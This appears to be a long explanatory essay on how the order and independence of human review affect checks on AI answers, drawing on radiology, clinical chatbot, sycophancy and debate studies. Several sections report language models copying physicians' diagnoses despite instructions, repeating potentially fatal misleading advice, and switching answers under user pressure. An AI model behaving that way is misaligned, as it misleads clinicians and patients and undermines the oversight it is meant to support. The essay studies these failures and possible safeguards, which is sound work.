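In the top row, where the AI makes only 50 errors, the radiologists introduce more errors than they correct in either order, so the hospital would get more right answers by accepting the AI's output without review. As an AI becomes more accurate, its reviewers have to be better at leaving its right answers alone if review is to improve the results.

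The break-even error rate is very uncertain. If judging first gained 8 points when the AI was wrong, instead of 4, it would give more right answers overall once the AI's error rate passed 20%. If it gained only 1 point, the AI would have to be wrong more than two thirds of the time. In Kokje and colleagues' experiment, judging first had the opposite effects. It gained 1.7 points when the AI was right and lost 9.3 when it was wrong, so it gives more right answers only if the AI is wrong less than about 15% of the time. To choose an order, a hospital would therefore have to know the AI's error rate and also try both orders with its own radiologists to see which way their answers move.

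The relevant error rate is the AI's rate on the cases reviewers see, as in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments. If a hospital lets its AI handle the easy scans, it may be better for radiologists to judge the remaining scans before seeing the AI's answer, even though the AI is rarely wrong overall. Their own accuracy would probably differ on those scans too, which would move the break-even point.

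Counting right answers also treats every mistake as equally bad. If the AI makes 100 errors per 1,000 findings, judging first is worthwhile only if accepting one of the AI's errors does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting one of its right answers. That ratio is hard to justify on medical grounds alone, because a missed tumour does the patient the same harm whether the radiologist accepted the AI's mistake or overruled its correct finding.

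A better question is which order leads to missed findings and which to false alarms. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer missed slightly fewer of the seldom-disputed findings that were present than those who saw the AI's answer first. They missed 8% versus 11% when the AI was right, and 25% versus 27% when it was wrong. They also raised more false alarms when the AI was right. But over all findings they missed slightly more (17% versus 16%), so the study is inconclusive.

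Kokje and colleagues do not recommend one order for every use. They suggest that delaying the AI's answer may suit high-risk work such as passport control or healthcare, where scepticism is valuable, and that showing it immediately may suit low-risk work where time matters more. They add that rejecting good advice becomes the greater concern when an AI is much more accurate than people. Their advice on high-risk work fits Fogliato and colleagues' results better than those of their own face-matching experiment, in which people who judged first missed more of the AI's errors.

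## Whether the AI's answer stays independent of the reviewer's

In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who recorded their findings first could not influence the AI's output, because the software read only the X-ray. The same is true of most experiments on judging first, which used image-reading software, statistical models or answers that the researchers had prepared in advance. A chatbot, however, responds to everything in the conversation. If a doctor types in her diagnosis along with the case, it may influence the chatbot's answer, even though she reached it without the AI's help.

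### A trial of both orders with a chatbot

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to act as a partner for diagnosis. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physician listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and recommended up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

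The 43 physicians in the judge-first group first answered using ordinary resources such as Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers. The 27 in the AI-first group pasted in only the case and read the AI's analysis before answering. The system could also write a synthesis, which consisted of a table showing whether each diagnosis came from the physician, the AI or both, and a short critique. The synthesis appeared automatically for the judge-first group and was optional for the AI-first group.

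| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Judge-first, after seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the judge-first group's answers before they consulted the AI. With the AI's help, both groups did significantly better than that, but the 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant (p = 0.22). The trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, and its results are compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for judging first to an 8-point advantage for seeing the AI's analysis first.

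The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient's care (p = 0.026). This is weak evidence against judging first. It was one of several secondary comparisons, and the test treated every case as separate even though each physician contributed several, which can make a chance difference look significant.

Unlike Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists, who hardly changed an answer, the physicians who judged first did use the AI. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. If they really did score lower than the AI-first group, they may have stuck to their first answers, or the AI may have given them a worse second opinion because it had read those answers.

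### Signs that the AI copied the physicians

The AI's instructions were to analyse the case "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input", but the team member who ran the sessions noticed that it did not seem to do so. Everett and colleagues therefore compared 29 of the AI's analyses from each group, covering the same two cases, with what judge-first physicians had written.

| | AI had not seen the physician's answers | AI had seen them |
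|---|---|---|
| All of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis | 3% | 48% |
| All of the physician's next steps appeared in it | 24% | 52% |

The first column shows how often the two matched by coincidence or because both reasoned well. The second is much higher, although the AI was supposed to do the same independent analysis. The sample was small (the 3% is a single case), and the researchers decided on the comparison only after noticing the pattern. The AI also listed five diagnoses, so it could include the physician's three and add two of its own.

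Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, confirmed the pattern on a larger scale. For each of 67 physicians' entries from the trial, they ran the case through GPT-4o 20 times with the entry and 20 times without it. The AI's list shared at least three diagnoses with the physician's in 79% of runs with the entry and 8% of runs without it. The instructions again told the model not to mimic the physician.

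They then tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model received the case alone, with an expert's reasoning, or with misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis and recommended poor next steps.

| What the AI read besides the case | Average change in how often it listed the correct diagnosis | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
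| Expert reasoning | +20.4 points | +9.2 to +44.2 |
| Misleading reasoning | −5.4 points | −29.8 to +0.2 |

Sharing one's reasoning with the AI improved its answers on average, but the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, so the AI could improve just by repeating it. A physician who has already thought of the right diagnosis gains little from having the AI repeat it. Sharing hurts physicians who have missed the diagnosis, and they most need a second opinion.

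GPT-4o lost the most accuracy, 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro, a later model from Google, lost essentially none. Versions that did more reasoning before answering tended to lose less, though not in every model family. The copying in Everett and colleagues' trial may therefore overstate the problem with newer models. But even models that lost little accuracy repeated some bad advice. Of the misleading next steps that clinicians judged could cause a patient's death, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting repeated 11%. On average across all the models, 32% of these steps appeared at least once, but only 5% appeared in more than half the runs.

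Models can also change their answer after the user disagrees. GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis every time the user argued for the right one, and from a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the user argued for a plausible wrong one. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering switched to the right diagnosis only 26–28% of the time and to the wrong one 6–7% of the time. Like human reviewers, models that resisted wrong advice tended to resist right advice too.

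Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user. One likely cause is training on people's ratings of answers, because people often rate agreement highly. In an experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), a model gave all of a £97 sum to charity in 20 out of 20 trials when asked directly, but in conversation with someone facing the same decision, it shifted toward that person's view. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models that judged a user's behaviour to be wrong in an independent evaluation often left that judgment out of their replies to the user.

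Lopez and colleagues think copying is harder to notice than open agreement. A physician can at least suspect flattery when a chatbot tells her she is right, but when her own diagnosis turns up in what the chatbot presents as an independent analysis, she cannot tell whether the chatbot would have included it without hearing it from her.

### Why reviewers reveal their answers

People influence their human advisers in the same way. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) found that people asking for a number included their own estimate 20–50% of the time. OBHDP (2024), which published the study, gives the example of asking how long a project will take and adding, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" People included their estimate more often when they wanted to seem capable and hardworking, and doing so did make a better impression. But it reduced the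 benefit of averaging the two opinions, because the adviser's errors overlapped with theirs.

Judging first seems to make people more likely to reveal their own view when they ask for advice. In two further experiments with 2,109 participants, *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found that people who had engaged more with a decision before seeking advice were more likely to do this. If a hospital tells its doctors to think for themselves before consulting a chatbot, the doctors' judgments may therefore become more independent, but the chatbot's answers may become less so because the doctors are more likely to tell it what they think.

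People may care less about impressing a chatbot than a colleague, but doctors who ask a chatbot to check a diagnosis usually have to reveal it. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, trainee general practitioners in Germany said they typically worked out possible diagnoses and then used a language model to check them.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a reviewer and an AI answer a yes-or-no question separately. If the reviewer is right with probability r, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

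chance that a shared answer is right = r × a / [r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − a)]

If the radiologist is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, a shared answer is right 97% of the time. Now suppose that she types in her finding and the AI simply repeats it in some share of cases, chosen at random. Over 1,000 scans, of which she misreads 200, the results would be:

| Share of cases in which the AI repeats her finding | Scans on which they agree | Shared answers that are right | Her errors that the AI contradicts |
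|---|---|---|---|
| None | 740 | 97% | 180 |
| Half | 870 | 87% | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 0 |

The more often the AI repeats the reviewer's answer, the more often they agree, and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. In the bottom row, she learns nothing from their agreement. Hiding the AI's answer from her is not enough to prevent this, because her answer can still influence the AI's. Even if neither sees the other's answer, the 97% isn't guaranteed, because some scans mislead both.

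The reviewer could allow for the copying if she knew how common it was, but people judge this badly. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2008), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, found that people judged more accurately from independent opinions but were more confident when the opinions depended on one another. In four experiments reported in *Psychological Science*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when every report of it came from one original source as when the reports came from several. This held even right after they had said that several sources were more believable.

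An AI that copies the reviewer's answer may also earn trust it doesn't deserve. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, explain that without feedback, agreement is a sensible sign of accuracy. If a reviewer and an adviser judge separately and the reviewer is usually right, a more accurate adviser will agree with her more often. Agreement stops being a reliable sign if they share biases or the adviser tailors its answers to hers. In nine experiments, 360 participants learned about pairs of computerised advisers and then chose between them. Without feedback, participants could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones to some extent, but they also favoured advisers that tended to agree with them. When choosing between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one, people who received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while the choices of people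 without feedback varied widely. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a scan showed cancer, so an AI that echoes her could seem reliable for a long time.

This false reassurance resembles Koehler and Beauregard's illusion of confirmation, except that the influence runs the other way. A longer conversation can add to it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* proves that this can happen even to an ideally rational user, if she doesn't realise that the AI is choosing evidence to fit her hypothesis. Suppose a doctor thinks a shadow is 70% likely to be a tumour and 30% likely to be an infection. A certain sign appears in 80% of tumours and 20% of infections, so finding it should raise her estimate for a tumour to 90%, and not finding it should lower her estimate to 37%. If the patient has an infection and she checks the patient for the sign, her estimate will fall to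 48% on average.

Suppose instead that she names one of the two conditions, choosing each with the probability she assigns it, and the AI generates an example of the one she named. If she treats the example as evidence about the patient, her estimate averaged across conversations stays at 70% whichever condition the patient has, because the example reflects only her guess. But in any single conversation, she will tend to become surer of the condition she named as the examples accumulate. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that picks whatever will most strengthen the user's stated view, and shows that this too can make a rational user confident of something false.

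The first of these studies also tested its prediction. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three had to be even. After each guess, a chatbot gave them another example. When the examples came from a list prepared in advance, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 chose the examples after reading their guesses. Confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale with the prepared list and rose by 5 with the ordinary chatbot, even though most of its users were wrong.

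An agreeable AI can still improve people's decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions in 30 kinds of task, from forecasting the stock market to sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. It gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it, but on average the conversation moved their choices away from the leaning. Accuracy also improved slightly on tasks with a correct answer. The opposing arguments were apparently more informative than the supporting ones. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot moved choices away from the leaning less, so the bias did matter. The experiment compared talking to the chatbot with not talking to it, so it doesn't show how much more an AI that hadn't learned the person's leaning would have helped.

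### Generating the AI's answer separately

A hospital can keep both judgments independent and still let the reviewer judge first. The AI analyses the case without access to her entry, and the hospital stores the AI's answer and shows it to her once she has recorded her own. The AI can produce its answer before she does, even though she sees it afterwards.

| Arrangement | Reviewer sees the AI's answer before judging | AI reads the reviewer's answer before judging |
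|---|---|---|
| AI-first | Yes | No |
| Judge-first, with her answer in the prompt | No | Yes |
| Judge-first, with a stored AI answer | No | No |

Lopez and colleagues recommend something close to this for models that conform easily. They would train clinicians to get the AI's list of diagnoses before entering their own reasoning. But if clinicians read the list as soon as it appears, they are using the AI-first order. Storing the list and reading it only after they have entered their reasoning avoids this.

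Telling an AI to ignore the reviewer's answer is a poor substitute for withholding it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models both sides of 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates over dishes, and varied only which side the user claimed as their own. Both models strongly favoured the user. They remained biased when asked to ignore which side was the user's or to answer as if they didn't know. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side. The models could not work out what they would have said without the information, and neither could the students whom Koehler and Beauregard told to disregard advice.

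But a model, unlike a person, can answer again without having seen the information. Christian and Mazor gave each model the answer of a fresh copy that didn't know which side was the user's. Both models mostly adopted that answer, and their bias fell much further than with any instruction. Some bias remained because they adopted the copy's answer more often when it favoured the user (for GPT-4.1, 83% of the time, compared with 76% when it didn't). Showing the reviewer the separate answer itself is therefore safer than showing her a summary from a model that has read her answer, such as the synthesis in Everett and colleagues' trial.

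Some evidence also suggests that answers are more useful to combine when they are made separately. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2 made forecasts, then revised them after seeing the median forecast of a group of people. Seeing the human median made the models more accurate, but averaging their original forecasts with that median was more accurate still. These models are old, and the study tested forecasting rather than reviewing, but the result fits Reif and colleagues' finding that sharing an estimate first makes averaging less useful.

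If the AI doesn't see the reviewer's entry, it may lack important information that she noticed. She could pass on what she observed, such as a new rash, without saying what she thinks it means. The AI could also read her reasoning after the hospital has stored the AI's first answer, and comment on it in a second one. She could then see whether the answer had changed and ask why.

If the AI has to be given the reviewer's reasoning from the start, adding that she is unsure helps. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the physician was not confident, GPT-5 regained the accuracy it had lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of expert reasoning. But the statement did not reliably stop it from repeating the most dangerous recommendations.

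No trial appears to have had clinicians judge first and then randomly assigned them an AI analysis that either had or had not drawn on their answers. In Everett and colleagues' trial, six physicians in the judge-first group did not follow the procedure in every case, and sometimes they pasted in the case without their own answers. The AI's second opinion on those cases was independent of the physician's, but there were too few of them to show whether it was any better.

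## Whether the check holds when the AI knows more than the reviewer

Generating the AI's answer separately keeps the reviewer from influencing it, but her own answer may still be of little use if the AI knows much more than she does. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored slightly higher than either group of physicians who used it. When a reviewer is weaker than the AI, a hospital may learn almost nothing about the AI by comparing their answers, even if she judges first or separately. How much her answer adds depends on how large her errors are and how much they overlap with the AI's.

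### The best weight for a weaker reviewer's estimate

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each estimate the volume of a tumour, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The hospital wants to combine the two estimates so that the result is as accurate as possible. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, give the best weight for one of two estimates, a result that goes back to work on forecasting by Bates and Granger in 1969. The best weight on the AI's estimate is

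w = (σh² − ρσhσa) / (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa)

where σh and σa are the typical errors of the human and the AI, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together. When it is 0, this is the formula that Bednarik and Schultze used.

Suppose the radiologist's typical error is 20 units and the AI's is 10. If their errors are unrelated, the AI's estimate gets a weight of 400 / 500, or 0.8. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weight is (400 − 100) / (500 − 200), or 1, so the radiologist's estimate adds nothing even though her errors are only moderately related to the AI's. The table compares three ways of combining the estimates. The AI alone would typically be off by 10 units.

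| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the AI | Typical error at the best weight | Typical error at a weight of 0.8 | Typical error from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 14.0 |

Even in the top row, the radiologist improves on the AI by only about a tenth, and only if the hospital gives her estimate the right weight. In every row, simple averaging is worse than using the AI alone.

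The best weight on her estimate falls to zero when the correlation between her errors and the AI's equals the AI's typical error divided by hers, which is 10 / 20 here, or 0.5. If the AI's typical error were 5, the weight would reach zero at a correlation of 0.25, and if it were 2, at 0.1. As the AI improves, her errors have to be less correlated with the AI's for her estimate to be worth including.

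*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a model that helps explain this threshold. In the model, the human and the AI each average a set of clues drawn from a common pool. The correlation reaches the threshold when the AI has every clue the human has, so her estimate adds nothing new. It also reaches the threshold when her estimate is the AI's plus random error of her own. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first and drifts toward it moves closer to this second case, so the order of advice can affect the correlation.

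Above the threshold, her estimate gets a negative weight. Both estimates are then probably wrong in the same direction, with hers further off, so the best estimate lies beyond the AI's, on the side away from hers. Radchenko and colleagues warn that negative weights are unstable because a small error in measuring the correlation can change them greatly. Forecasters usually set such weights to zero.

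People also tend to treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, and so count the shared evidence twice. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect. In the table, a radiologist who knows the typical size of her own error and the AI's, but assumes the errors are unrelated, would give the AI a weight of 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, her combined estimate would then be worse than the AI's own, with a typical error of 10.6 rather than 10.

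In their model, how much harm this does depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If she has little of it, AI advice helps her from the start. If she has a moderate amount, advice from a weak AI worsens her performance and only a strong AI improves it. If she has most of it, AI advice never produces the best result, and the person should work alone until the AI is good enough to do the work alone. If AI systems keep improving and people don't get better at using them, the AI alone eventually performs best in all three cases.

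But the model also shows why a person with different information can be valuable. In one of the paper's examples, 0.1% of patients have a disease, and a physician and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. If their flags draw on different evidence, such as a bedside examination and laboratory records, the chance of disease is only 6.5% after one flag but 83% after both.

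The weights in the table also assume that the hospital combines the two estimates in the same way for every scan. A radiologist whose estimate should get no weight on average could still improve the result if she or the hospital could tell which scans the AI was likely to get wrong.

### How far people's errors overlap with an AI's

People's errors seem to overlap less with an AI's than two AI systems' errors do with each other. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to spot AI-generated images among possible legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation in correctness was 0.26–0.34 between people and models and 0.66–0.84 between pairs of models.

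*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a smaller gap on questions about AI safety. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and an AI was right 65.3% of the time, but often on different questions. The correlation between people and a model was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models. Someone who always knew whether to believe the group or the AI would have been right on 78–79% of the questions. If their errors had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 87%.

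These correlations describe which questions each side got right, not how large its errors were, so they can't go directly into the formula for the best weight. They also come from tasks where people's performance was at least fairly close to the AI's. An overlap in errors also doesn't show what a reviewer would do when she can see the AI's answer.

Correlated errors matter for a hospital considering replacing its reviewer with a second AI. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three AI models made forecasts on 568 questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. Errors among human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1–0.3. When two forecasts are combined and their errors have a correlation of 0.77, the weaker one should get no weight once its typical error is 30% larger than the other's, whereas at a correlation of 0.2 its error would have to be five times as large.

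*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. A stronger second AI is a more accurate reviewer, but it may therefore share more of the errors the hospital wants it to catch.

### Checking a model on questions that people can barely answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew less than the AI they were checking. In the first of two studies, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first recorded how likely they thought each of the two possible answers was. They then questioned an OpenAI model and gave a final probability. The whole process took about seven minutes per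 question. When the researchers asked the model directly, it answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

Participants' first answers were right 55% of the time, little better than chance. After talking to the model they were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by adopting its direct answers. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%.

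Participants showed some ability to tell when the model was wrong. Their odds on its answer typically rose about 4.5-fold when it was right, but still rose about 2.2-fold when it was wrong. Each of the 192 participants answered one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of them (about 38%) ended up right. Given their overall accuracy of 71%, this implies that participants were right on about 82% of the questions that the model got right.

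In 20 of those 72 successes, participants contributed little, because the model happened to argue for the correct answer during the conversation despite having given the wrong one when asked directly. In another 40, participants did real checking, by drawing out contradictions or piecing together the right answer from the model's replies, but this worked on only about a fifth of the model's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues also warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

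Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. Since only one answer could be right, at least one of the arguments had to be flawed. These participants deferred less than the others, with their odds on the model's answer rising about threefold rather than fivefold, and they were more often right when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right. This makes the arguments more promising than most forcing designs and changes of order, which tend to reduce the use of good advice along with bad.

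The evidence is still limited. The researchers had not planned to compare accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall (73% compared with 69%). The arguments also made participants' probability estimates less accurate. Participants who read both arguments were less sure of the model's answer, which was right three times out of four.

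### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they recorded a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and recorded another probability. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer.

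Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group beat the model. Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think this was confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who found support for one of the model's claims may have taken it as support for the whole answer. Later participants received $15 for every correct answer, but the pattern remained.

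The research questions may have made things slightly worse. People who received them moved less toward GPT-4's right answers and just as far toward its wrong ones. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help.

Every group in both studies recorded a judgment before seeing or hearing the model's answer, and this did not prevent people from deferring to the model. Because no group got the answer first, the studies can't show whether recording a judgment first made people defer less.

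The first judgment in the second study was also little more than a hunch, because participants had only read the question when they made it. They did nearly all of their work after reading the AI's answer. A radiologist who judges first, by contrast, has already studied the scan. Judging first would better protect the independence of a reviewer in the participants' position if she did her research before recording her judgment.

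Results from a small extra group suggest that this could work. Ten people answered the same questions using only web searches, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as GPT-4 and the 106 people who had seen its answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, but two others scored only 50% and 58%.

If people who researched alone were right 73% of the time, GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, the two would agree on about 62% of the questions and be right on 89% of those. The people who saw GPT-4's answer before researching were about as accurate as GPT-4, so their research did not measurably improve on its answers. But ten people are too few to establish this, Recchia and colleagues did not assign them at random, and the participants' errors may well have overlapped with GPT-4's.

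A reviewer who can't do the research has less to gain from working separately from the AI. Participants in the first study started at 55% accuracy, and the hybrid confirmation tree does worse than the AI alone when people are that close to chance.

Hiding the AI's answer may not be enough either. Recchia and colleagues point out that reviewers can often guess it. If a laboratory asks a reviewer to judge whether its AI is telling the truth when it claims to share the laboratory's goals, the reviewer already knows what the AI claims. She may also believe it because the AI is usually right about other things. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect and suggest testing whether oversight methods still work despite it.

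### An earlier success and a possible explanation

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging. People who could question a model did better than the model alone or people working without it, on both factual exam questions and reading comprehension. Participants credited strategies such as cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that longer conversations were associated with worse answers on the factual questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people mostly answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

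With that strategy, a person and a model can do better together than either does alone, even if the person finds no flaw in the model's reasoning. The strategy depends on the person having knowledge the model lacks, and such knowledge becomes rarer as models improve. The pattern doesn't prove that people used the strategy, because difficult questions may lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear in the reading comprehension task, where people using the model still did better than people or the model alone.

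### Consultancy and debate

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a situation resembling what researchers call consultancy, where a single AI argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and the judge decides between them. The hope is that the judge will recognise a flaw they couldn't find alone when the other AI points it out.

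Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both on claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. The human judges recorded an answer and their confidence, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic, so their first answers were right about half the time.

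*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar experiment on claims about COVID-19, in which the researchers first measured participants' beliefs. The table shows accuracy before and after in both studies, and includes two of the AI models that Carro and colleagues used as judges.

| Study | Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
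| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People with mainstream beliefs | 63% → 56% | 64% → 71% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | – | 85% → 90% |

In Carro and colleagues' study, people improved after reading a debate but not after questioning a consultant. However, the debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final score of 58% is still a weak check, and the difference from the consultancy group's 49% could be due to chance, since the percentages imply that about 90 people read a debate and 80 questioned a consultant.

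Among the model judges, debate significantly helped GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse after debate, but that drop could be random variation. These models answered about 85% of the questions correctly without help, so a persuasive argument for the wrong answer could lower their accuracy more than that of people who started near chance.

Combining several human judges helped more than asking any one of them. When Carro and colleagues let small groups vote and gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves added nothing. Among people who had read debates, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A hospital could act on the confident judgments and send the others to somebody else, although only 28% of judgments met that standard.

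Consultancy in these experiments is harder on the reviewer than ordinary review, because the researchers assigned the consultant a side and it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. In normal use, an AI argues for the answer it has chosen, and if that answer is usually right, a reviewer who simply believes it will do well. Researchers call this version open consultancy, and Recchia and colleagues used it in their studies. In 2025, they knew of no published test in which human judges of a leading model had done better with another method than with open consultancy.

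*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) did use open consultancy as the comparison, but its judges were AI models. In its version of debate, a stronger model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Adding the critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

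Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7–10 percentage points, while the share of right ones it rejected stayed about the same. Few of the methods tried on people have reduced wrong approvals without increasing wrong rejections. The critic gave the judge something specific to look at, such as an input on which a program fails. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

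According to Elasky and colleagues, debate succeeds only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tests what the critic says. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. If people behave similarly, giving a radiologist a second AI that critiques the first could make her a worse check on the first, because she might summarise the two AIs' positions instead of looking at the scan.

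### When the disagreement exposes the reviewer's mistake

A reviewer's independent answer can still be useful when the AI is better than she is, because a disagreement may reveal her own error. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers then gave the problems to AI agents and compared the final answers with the specialists'.

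GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 49 of the 50. Its score was lower at first because several more of its answers didn't match the specialists' solutions. The researchers went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in those solutions. After the corrections, the AI's answer was right in each of these cases.

The specialists could compare the AI's answers with their own solutions because they had prepared those solutions first. If they had only read and approved the AI's work, they would have had no reason to recheck their own. Some of them had used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so the two sets of answers were not fully independent.

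Given this result, a disagreement is less likely to mean that the AI is wrong. Suppose a specialist is right on 90% of 1,000 problems and an AI on 98%, with unrelated errors. Two wrong numerical answers seldom match, so the specialist and the AI would disagree on about 118 problems, and the AI would be wrong on 20 of them (17%). In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the AI was wrong on 85 of the 220 disagreements (39%).

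A hospital or laboratory that investigated its staff's disagreements with such an accurate AI would therefore mostly find its own staff's mistakes. That work may be worthwhile if the corrected answers matter, as they did in a collection of problems meant for testing other AI systems. But it is an inefficient way to find the AI's mistakes, and a specialist who has been wrong in five disagreements may stop looking carefully and give way in a sixth, where the AI is wrong.

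The procedure also requires a specialist who can solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. Most reviewers would therefore have no first answer to record for most of them.

### What a weaker reviewer can still judge for herself

Someone who can't solve a problem may still be able to say what conditions any solution must meet. Other agents in the physics tests made fairly simple mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 solved one problem using starting values from a related paper, although the question gave different ones. Two weaker models applied formulas from a paper about five dimensions to a question about four. A reader who couldn't have done either calculation might have caught the first mistake by comparing the starting values with those in the question.

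She could write such requirements down before she sees the AI's answer. This would adapt the judge-first order to someone with no answer of her own, since she would commit to tests instead of a conclusion. The AI's reasoning could not influence which tests she chose. None of the experiments on people described here tried this. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, the AI supplied the questions for checking its answer, and participants received both together.

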